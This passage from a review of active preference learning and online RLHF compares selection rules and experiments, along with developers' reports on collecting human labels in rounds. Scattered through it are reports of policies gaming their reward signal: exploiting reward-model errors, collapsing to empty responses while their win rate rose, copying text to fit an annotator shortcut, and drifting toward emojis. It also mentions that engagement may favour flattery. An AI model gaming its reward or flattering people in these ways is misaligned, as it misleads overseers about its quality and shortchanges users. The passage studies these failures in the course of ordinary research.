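D-optimal design chooses the pair that most increases the determinant of $V$, which reduces the overall uncertainty about the reward model's parameters. Adding a pair multiplies the determinant by $1+\sigma'(m)\,\text{width}^2$, so this rule also favours wide pairs but gives less weight to those with a predictable winner. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, subtract the absolute margin from a multiple of the width, $c\cdot\text{width}-|m|$, to find pairs whose winner is still in doubt.

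*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) applied double Thompson sampling to language models. The method uses a set of slightly different reward models, like those of Asghari and colleagues. It picks one of these models at random and takes the response that model scores highest. It then keeps picking models at random until one scores a different response highest, and sends the two responses to the judge.

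Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with these estimates:

| | A and B | B and C | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted margin | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Confidence width | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Increase in determinant | 2% | 12% | 10% |
| Twice the width minus the margin | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The smallest-margin rule chooses A and B, while the largest-margin rule and the confidence width both choose A and C. D-optimal design and the rule of Zhao and Jun choose B and C. Entropy is the same for all three pairs because they share a prompt. If the errors in the scores are normally distributed, with the widths as standard deviations, A is probably the best response, B has about a 4% chance of being the best, and C about 2%. Double Thompson sampling therefore usually compares A with B.

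### Why selection needs rounds

These estimates become outdated as labels arrive. If the predicted margins stay the same, ten labels on B and C reduce that pair's width from 0.9 to 0.61. They also reduce the width for A and C from 1.0 to 0.71, although no judge has compared those two. Zhao and Jun's rule would now choose A and B. A developer who selected a large batch using only the original widths could use much of the budget on pairs that provide nearly the same information.

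In the practical version of their method, Das and colleagues keep the features fixed and leave out the weights $\sigma'(m_s)$. The matrix then depends only on which pairs have been chosen, so a developer could select all the pairs before a judge labels any. Rounds become necessary when the selection rule uses predicted margins or when training changes the features.

### Early results

Das and colleagues proved that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, all but one of the prompts give the reward model the same information, and a model fitted to them gets the remaining prompt wrong. With a million prompts and 60,000 labels, random choice leads to this error with a probability of about 89%. With their active method, the shortfall on the worst prompt shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of labels. But this result covers only the worst prompt, and random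 choice in the example does badly on just one prompt in a million.

They then tested the method on film reviews, using GPT-2 and a sentiment classifier as the judge. A reward model trained on 250 selected pairs was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random pairs. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, a policy trained with labels for 2,000 selected pairs won 60% of comparisons against one trained with labels for random pairs. The researchers had built this training set to contain many close pairs and few easy ones, which they said would make careful selection more important.

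Dwaracherla and colleagues found a larger gain. For each randomly drawn prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and the selection rule chose two of them. A simulated annotator based on the larger Gemini Pro labelled 32 pairs at a time, and the reward model trained on the most recent 3,200 labels. Double Thompson sampling with ten small reward networks matched the result of 30,000 randomly chosen pairs with about a tenth as many labels.

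The result also depended on how the rule used uncertainty. A rule that favoured high-scoring responses without estimating uncertainty did worse than double Thompson sampling. Another rule chose the pair whose predicted win probability varied most across the networks, as Asghari and colleagues later did. It performed very well at first but fell far behind, possibly because it kept choosing pairs that reduced uncertainty about responses already known to be poor.

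Dwaracherla and colleagues measured quality without training a policy. They had Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each test prompt and took the one the reward model scored highest. The tenfold saving therefore applies to learning to pick a good response from a large set, which is also how the rule collected its data.

### Recent gains over random choice

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, adapted the confidence width to DPO. In place of fixed features, they use the gradient of the policy's own DPO reward, which shows how the policy's weights would have to change to raise the score of a response:

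$$\big\lVert \nabla r_\theta(x,y_1)-\nabla r_\theta(x,y_2)\big\rVert_{V^{-1}}$$

This is the width formula with the difference in gradients as $z$ and without the weights in $V$. Because gradients change as the policy trains, the method recomputes them every round. It also updates $V$ after each choice within a batch, so that the next pair differs from those already chosen.

The experiments compared ActiveDPO with random choice, the method of Das and colleagues and a margin rule. They covered summarisation and long answers to questions, with Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B as policies. In each round, the policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 pairs, and the selection method chose 50 to label. A public reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results. ActiveDPO achieved a higher average reward than the other methods, although in one setting they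 matched its reward by the last round. The method of Das and colleagues was at a disadvantage because it did not generate new responses each round.

The margin rule, which favoured pairs with large margins, started well on Llama 2 but ended below random choice. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model predicts poorly early on, so many of its large-margin predictions are wrong and labels can correct them, but that later most of these predictions are right and labels add little.

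They also fine-tuned Gemma 2B on two different halves of a dataset, then trained both versions on each of three sets of preference pairs. The set that worked best for one version worked worst for the other. This is a reason to choose pairs based on the model being trained, and to be cautious about reusing pairs chosen for another model.

In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested a method of the same name on mathematics and physics questions, with a budget of 300 labels in each of four rounds. GPT-5, which could see the correct answers, provided the labels. CoAct generates eight answers to each question and pairs the most common with the least common. It uses half the labels on questions where the eight answers agree least, and the other half on questions where the answers agree but which look unlike those the model has already solved. CoAct then labels many of the remaining pairs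 itself and writes new questions.

The table shows the percentage accuracy after the fourth round. The combined rule selects prompts with high entropy and then keeps those with the smallest margins.

| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Random | Combined rule | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 23.5 | 34.6 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 4.6 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | WebInstruct | 7.7 | 9.6 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
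| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | MATH | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | WebInstruct | 35.9 | 44.1 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

The paper emphasises gains of 8 to 13 points, but these are relative to the untrained models. Choosing pairs at random produced about half of this improvement on average. CoAct also trained on about three to six times as many pairs as it had labelled. When Llama was trained only on the labelled pairs that CoAct selected, it scored 36.4% on GSM8K, 12.0% on MATH and 13.5% on WebInstruct. These scores were close to those from random choice on the first two benchmarks and below those from the combined rule on all three, so most of CoAct's advantage came from its self-labelled pairs and new questions.

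The combined rule gives better evidence that selection helps, because it differs from the random baseline only in which pairs it labels. It beat random choice in five of the six settings, by 3.3 points on average. Its two largest gains were on WebInstruct, which has just 156 test questions, so each question is worth 0.64 points.

Zhao and Jun compared their rule with five others, including random choice, the smallest margin, the confidence width and D-optimal design. In their theoretical analysis, there are $d$ unrelated comparisons, all with a margin of 1 except one, which has a small margin $\epsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a width rule keeps labelling the easy pairs and needs $d/\epsilon^2$ labels to identify every winner, while their rule needs $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With $d=100$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200.

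Zhao and Jun tested their rule on human-labelled dialogues, in batches of 50 labels and averaged over 50 runs. They trained only a linear reward model on top of a frozen language model, Gemma 2 2B. Their rule was the most accurate at predicting held-out labels. D-optimal design did well at first and then improved little. The smallest-margin rule started slowly, probably because early margins are unreliable, but nearly caught up. When the reward models chose among eight responses to each prompt, two outside judges also favoured the new rule's choices, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. Zhao and Jun didn't train a policy, and they leave open how much a better reward model would improve one.

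### When random choice does as well

The strongest negative result comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Random Is Hard to Beat*). They ran online DPO on four models of up to 7 billion parameters, with a budget of 10,000 pairs. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. The active rule picked the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest margins. Judges ranged from a weak reward model based on DeBERTa, an older language model, to GPT-5. Each configuration ran with three random seeds.

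Active selection had the higher average win rate against the fine-tuned starting model in 10 of the 27 configurations, and random choice in the other 17. With GPT-5 models as judges, random choice did better in all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points. On general instructions with these judges, the actively trained policies beat the starting model only 49% to 52% of the time, so training on the actively selected labels had produced almost no improvement.

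Oh and colleagues also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. These five configurations show how much the results varied:

| Task and judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma 2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
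| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 ± 0.30 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 ± 0.10 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |

The first two rows are the main evidence for active selection. With Beaver, a reward model for safety, Gemma 2B lost an average of 9.55 points of benchmark accuracy when pairs were chosen at random, and none with active selection. The large spread suggests that one of the three random runs collapsed, losing roughly 30 points, and that the other two barely changed. In one such collapse, Gemma's responses shrank from about 206 characters to zero, while its win rate as measured with Beaver rose above 70%.

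Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may reduce variance when training is fragile. In the last row of the table, however, the active runs were the unstable ones, which makes this conclusion less certain. Across all 27 configurations, average losses of more than nine points occurred six times with random selection and three times with active selection. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance.

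### The cost of selection

Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random choice. One cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. The extra time went into generating candidates and computing their entropy and margins. ActiveDPO also needs a gradient for every candidate response. To limit the resources this takes, Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for a small set of added weights and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

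This overhead matters more when a model provides the labels than when people do. If each cycle in the experiment by Oh and colleagues covered one batch of 64 pairs, selection added less than three seconds of processor time per label. That is a large increase for a reward model, which labels pairs almost instantly, but trivial compared with the time a person needs to read and compare two answers. With human annotators, the stronger objection to selection is that labels for the selected pairs were no more useful than labels for random ones.

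### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is the measure of uncertainty. Oh and colleagues' rule ends by choosing the pairs the policy is most confident about, whereas Xu and colleagues' combined rule chooses the pairs it is least confident about. Both groups say they based their rule on a 2024 method by Muldrew and colleagues. Neither group compared the two versions, so much of the disagreement might come from the direction of the margin rule, or from differences in the tasks and judges.

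Dwaracherla and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Zhao and Jun compared other selection rules while keeping the rest of the training fixed, and all found that some active rules do much better than others. The negative result is therefore evidence against one rule rather than against active selection in general, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge.

The studies also differ in what the rule selects. Dwaracherla and colleagues drew prompts at random and used the rule to choose two of 100 responses, or one of 4,950 possible pairs, for each prompt. Oh and colleagues selected prompts first, but judges' preferences aren't necessarily hard to predict on a prompt with high entropy. No study here compares applying the same rule to prompts with applying it to responses.

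A separate reward model may also help, since several small networks can estimate uncertainty directly, while a single DPO policy provides only a margin. None of these studies tests the same selection rule with and without a separate reward model. ActiveDPO and the combined rule of Xu and colleagues both beat random choice without one, so its absence can't fully explain the negative result.

Model size cannot explain the conflicting results either, because Lin and colleagues reported gains on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, about the same range as in the negative study. How much the model still has to learn may matter more. On GSM8K, the gap between the best and worst methods was 9 points for Llama, which started at 24%, but only 1.3 points for Qwen, which started at 88%. Oh and colleagues suggest that strong pretraining leaves little to gain from selecting pairs, but they did not test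 models above 7 billion parameters. They have released their code, so a first check would be to rerun their experiment with the smallest margins instead of the largest.

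## What developers report from training with human annotators

Nearly all the experiments described so far used a model as the judge, so their gains may not carry over to human labelling. In two direct comparisons with human judges, from 2019 and 2022, labels on fresh responses worked better. Most later evidence comes from developers' accounts of building their own products, and these accounts rarely include a comparison.

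### Early comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, usually taking three to five seconds per pair. A reward model learned from their choices while the policy trained against it, and the contractors kept receiving new clips of the policy's behaviour.

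In one test, the team collected labels only at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the true goal, because no label covered the situations that the policy reached later. In the game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so volleys repeated endlessly. The labels in this test came from the games' true scores, not from people.

On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as labels computed from the true score, or slightly worse, and often did only as well as 40% fewer computed labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the shortfall comes partly from errors, disagreements between contractors and an uneven pace of work. If a contractor labels many clips in one sitting, the clips all come from nearly the same policy and cover a narrow range of behaviour.

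Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Annotators at the labelling company Scale AI picked the best of four responses to each prompt. In the offline version, they judged only the starting model's responses. In the online version, they judged the current policy's responses throughout training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times, each time with one pass over all the labels collected so far.

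The same pool of annotators then decided which version's responses were better, by a majority vote of three:

| Task | Labels for each version | Online preferred | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, happy text | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Vivid description | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% instead of 64% for Reddit posts. On the two style tasks, 5,000 labels worked as well as 20,000, which may be why fresh responses added nothing.

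The summarisation results are less certain than they look because they varied much more between training runs than between samples of articles. Each figure covers 1,024 articles, so the choice of articles contributes a standard error of only about 1.5 points. But on Reddit posts, an online model trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Since doubling the labels can appear to make a model worse, a 64% win rate between two single runs could also be partly luck, although online collection did better on both datasets.

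The annotators' judgement was also a problem. The online models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Annotators preferred these models' summaries to ones written by people in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news, possibly because checking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues say that online collection made quality control harder, so they failed to detect and penalise the copying. Because the same annotators supplied the training labels and judged the final comparison, the online models may have done better partly because they fit this shortcut more closely.

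Online collection also made the engineering difficult. The system had to gather labels, train the reward model and train the policy at the same time, and a bug in any part broke the whole run. The team often had to switch to offline training to find the fault. By the time they identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's labels. The team concluded that working in batches was the best compromise. In each batch, developers collect labels, train the reward model, and keep it fixed while the policy trains, before collecting more labels.

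### Anthropic's comparison with equal amounts of data

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used rounds of this kind at Anthropic, mostly with models of 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. For helpfulness, they picked the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the worse one. The team collected the comparisons in three stages:

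| Stage | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | starting model, with a reward model usually choosing the best of 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | successive RLHF models | 22,000 | none |

The online stage lasted about five weeks, with new models roughly every week. In each round, the team added the latest comparisons to all the earlier ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, trained new policies against them, and gave these policies to the crowdworkers. RLHF tends to make a model's replies less varied, so the team deployed several versions at once.

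An earlier experiment had shown why new labels might help. Bai and colleagues split the data from the first two stages in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against only one. The two reward models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples and then diverged, a sign that the policies were exploiting errors in the model they were trained against. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of comparisons between high-quality replies, which better policies could provide.

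Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online models to models trained on only the first two stages. But the online models had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled test on helpfulness. With identical settings, they trained one policy on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on almost the same number, about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

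This is the strongest evidence from human labels that judging later models' replies is more useful than judging the same number from the starting model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fresh replies. The mixture was more varied, and only a third of it came from the weekly rounds. Prompts also differed, because each run took many of its prompts from its own comparisons. Bai and colleagues also warn that their pool of crowdworkers changed and that its quality probably improved, so the later labels may have been more accurate. In a cleaner test, the same people would also have labeled new replies from the starting model during the same weeks.

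The weekly rounds did not end overoptimisation either. The policies improved substantially during training, but crowdworkers' ratings still rose less than the reward model predicted.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta used rounds on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of open models, reports 1,418,091 human comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356. More than half came from the last four batches, because Meta had hired more annotators and they had become faster.

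Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of the chat model. Before each one, it collected comparisons of the latest models' responses, on the grounds that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the responses change. The training method also changed along the way:

- Up to version 3, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned on these answers. It used only answers from the version immediately before.
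- Version 3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then brought back the best answers from all earlier versions, and says that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures.
- After version 4, Meta added a stage of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, following the fine-tuning on selected answers.

The poetry problem is a practical reason to keep old data, even when new data matches the current policy better. This reason applies to the answers used to train the policy, not to the labels used to train the reward model.

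Labels also became harder to learn from. As the chat model improved, annotators rated far more pairs as nearly equal. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of helpfulness pairs when one response was significantly better, but on only 54.7% when the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. Bai and colleagues saw the same trend at Anthropic. Their final reward model correctly predicted 74% of choices on base data, 70% on rejection-sampling data and 67% on online data. Labels from late rounds cover more relevant responses but may provide less information about which response is better.

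For Llama 3, Meta discarded pairs in which annotators saw little difference between the responses. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used only pairs in which annotators rated the winner "better" or "significantly better", both for the reward model and for DPO. The remaining labels are clearer, but Meta paid for some labels that it didn't use.

Llama 3 went through six rounds of alignment training, each with new human annotations and with harder prompts as the models improved. Its developers trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used only the newest batches for DPO. This fits Wolf and colleagues' findings on pooling labels for the reward model and Tang and colleagues' findings on matching preference pairs to the current policy.

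Each round also produced new examples for supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt collected during human annotation, a recent model, usually the best from the previous round, wrote 10 to 30 responses, and the reward model picked one. Training on these responses can pass a model's flaws on to the next version. In the early rounds, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in the data and wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. Training the largest model on its own programming solutions didn't help, and sometimes made it worse, until Meta began running and testing the code.

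The Llama reports show that a company can collect more than a million human labels in rounds and produce a strong model, but not how much of the improvement came from the rounds. During the Llama 2 project, Meta also increased its data about 255-fold from the first batch, hired annotators, asked for more complex prompts, collected more multi-turn conversations and changed its training method. A single batch of 1.4 million comparisons of the starting model's responses might have produced part of the same gain, but testing this would have been very expensive.

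### Fewer human labels between rounds

Other developers collect human labels once and then use a reward model to score responses in later rounds. The Chinese company 01.AI did this for Yi-Lightning, as described in *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024). The company trained its reward model first on public preference datasets and then on human ratings of responses from several stages of supervised fine-tuning. It trained the policy with one stage of offline DPO, followed by two online iterations. In each online iteration, the latest policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model's scores determined the preference pair.

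The report mentions no new human labels between the iterations. The human ratings therefore covered only responses from before preference training, while the reward model had to score responses increasingly different from those. Two iterations may be few enough to keep this problem manageable. In October 2024, the finished model ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models, but 01.AI gives no score for the model before its online iterations.

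Some teams, including those behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, have removed human judges from this step altogether.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed them between January 2024 and April 2025, combining rounds of human annotation with continuous reinforcement learning. The main goal was engagement, measured by how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much those users interacted with them (depth).

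Each cycle has these steps:

1. Deploy the latest model and collect conversations, filtered for privacy and safety.
2. Have trained annotators rank alternative responses by how engaging they are.
3. Train new reward models on all the preference data so far.
4. Fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B on selected responses, then apply a small amount of DPO, mainly for urgent safety and style fixes.
5. Run reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps writing new responses and the reward model scores them.
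6. Test the new model on a random share of users before the next deployment.

Annotators still provide preferences in rounds, but the policy trains on new responses between rounds. Meta first used an online form of DPO for the fifth step, then switched to a variant of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt. In a test on users, the switch raised breadth by 1.52%. Nie and colleagues call the development of conversational AI "largely opaque", so it is hard to tell how many other companies work this way.

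### Tests on successive batches and real users

The same project provides unusually direct evidence that a reward model becomes outdated. Nie and colleagues tested four successive reward models on four batches of preferences, in which annotators judged the last reply in a recorded conversation. These are the percentages of choices that each model predicted correctly:

| Newest batch in the training data | September 2024 | October | November | December |
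|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Every model predicted more than 70% of choices in the batches it had trained on, but only 56% to 62% in later ones. When annotators chatted with the characters live, the September model scored between 50.0% and 51.3% on the later batches, about the same as guessing. Adding a new batch to the training data restored accuracy without reducing it on older batches, which supports training on all the labels together.

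The reason accuracy fell is less clear. A changing policy is one likely cause, but each batch also had its own mix of conversations, and the annotation questions changed during the project. Training on October's labels didn't help predict November's or December's, which would be surprising if the policy were simply drifting steadily in one direction.

One of Meta's tests on users isolates a different kind of freshness, that of the prompts. The team ran reinforcement learning twice from the same checkpoint, once with prompts from conversations with the latest model and once with prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Each prompt was an unfinished conversation, so it included the model's earlier replies. The policy wrote new final responses in both runs. Recent prompts led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than older ones.

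Meta assigned users to the two models at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain this result. The result suggests that matching both the conversation and the final response to the current model matters. Most laboratory experiments used fixed datasets of prompts, so they could not detect this effect. However, engagement is a poor measure of quality because people might, for example, talk longer to a character that flatters them.

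One training cycle went badly even though Meta collected fresh labels in every cycle. The reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from users, compared with the usual 50% to 65%, but on 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. With real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had also started to use far more emojis. Meta now aims for a reward model win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning, so it limits how far the policy can move before the next labels arrive.

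Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, but the rounds don't account for all of the increase. In version 9, for example, generating images on request added 1.7% to breadth. Breadth rose another 2.1% in version 10, mainly because the model sent images without being asked.

### The practical costs of rounds

Rounds take time even when the labels are quick to produce. Ziegler and colleagues paused policy training whenever the labels fell behind schedule, and kept at least 1,000 requests waiting so that annotators had work. If a developer updated the model after every 64 labels, as Asghari and colleagues did in simulation, a queue of that size would leave each new label about 16 updates behind the policy. Very frequent updates with human annotators are therefore less on-policy than in the simulations.

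*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes repeated rounds of human annotation as effective but expensive and slow. Dong and colleagues used a reward model instead of people because open-source groups can rarely afford human labels in every round. The way responses are generated can also make each label more expensive. At Anthropic, the rejection-sampling models took longer to reply, so Bai and colleagues raised the crowdworkers' pay.

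Annotators and their instructions change during a long project. If a new group prefers shorter answers, for example, a reward model trained on all the labels would learn a mixture of two standards. Nie and colleagues kept their guidelines as constant as they could, and believe this is why new batches did not conflict with old ones. Developers could measure such drift by having annotators relabel a fixed set of old pairs in every round, although this would use part of the label budget.

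Checking whether a round helped may require extra labels too. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair. Training raised a reward model's accuracy, measured against a single person's choices, from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. On pairs where all three people agreed, the same model improved from 66.8% to 71.0%. A team that buys only one label per pair could therefore miss a real improvement. It doesn't need three labels per pair for training, though, because models trained on single judgements did about as well on the unanimous pairs as models trained only on unanimous judgements.

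Each round also repeats much of the training. Anthropic trained new reward models and policies every week, and Meta starts again from Llama 3.1 70B for each new version of its character models. Starting again limits the damage from a bad round, but the developer must pay for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and safety tests each time. For a small team, these costs may limit the number of rounds before the price of the labels does.
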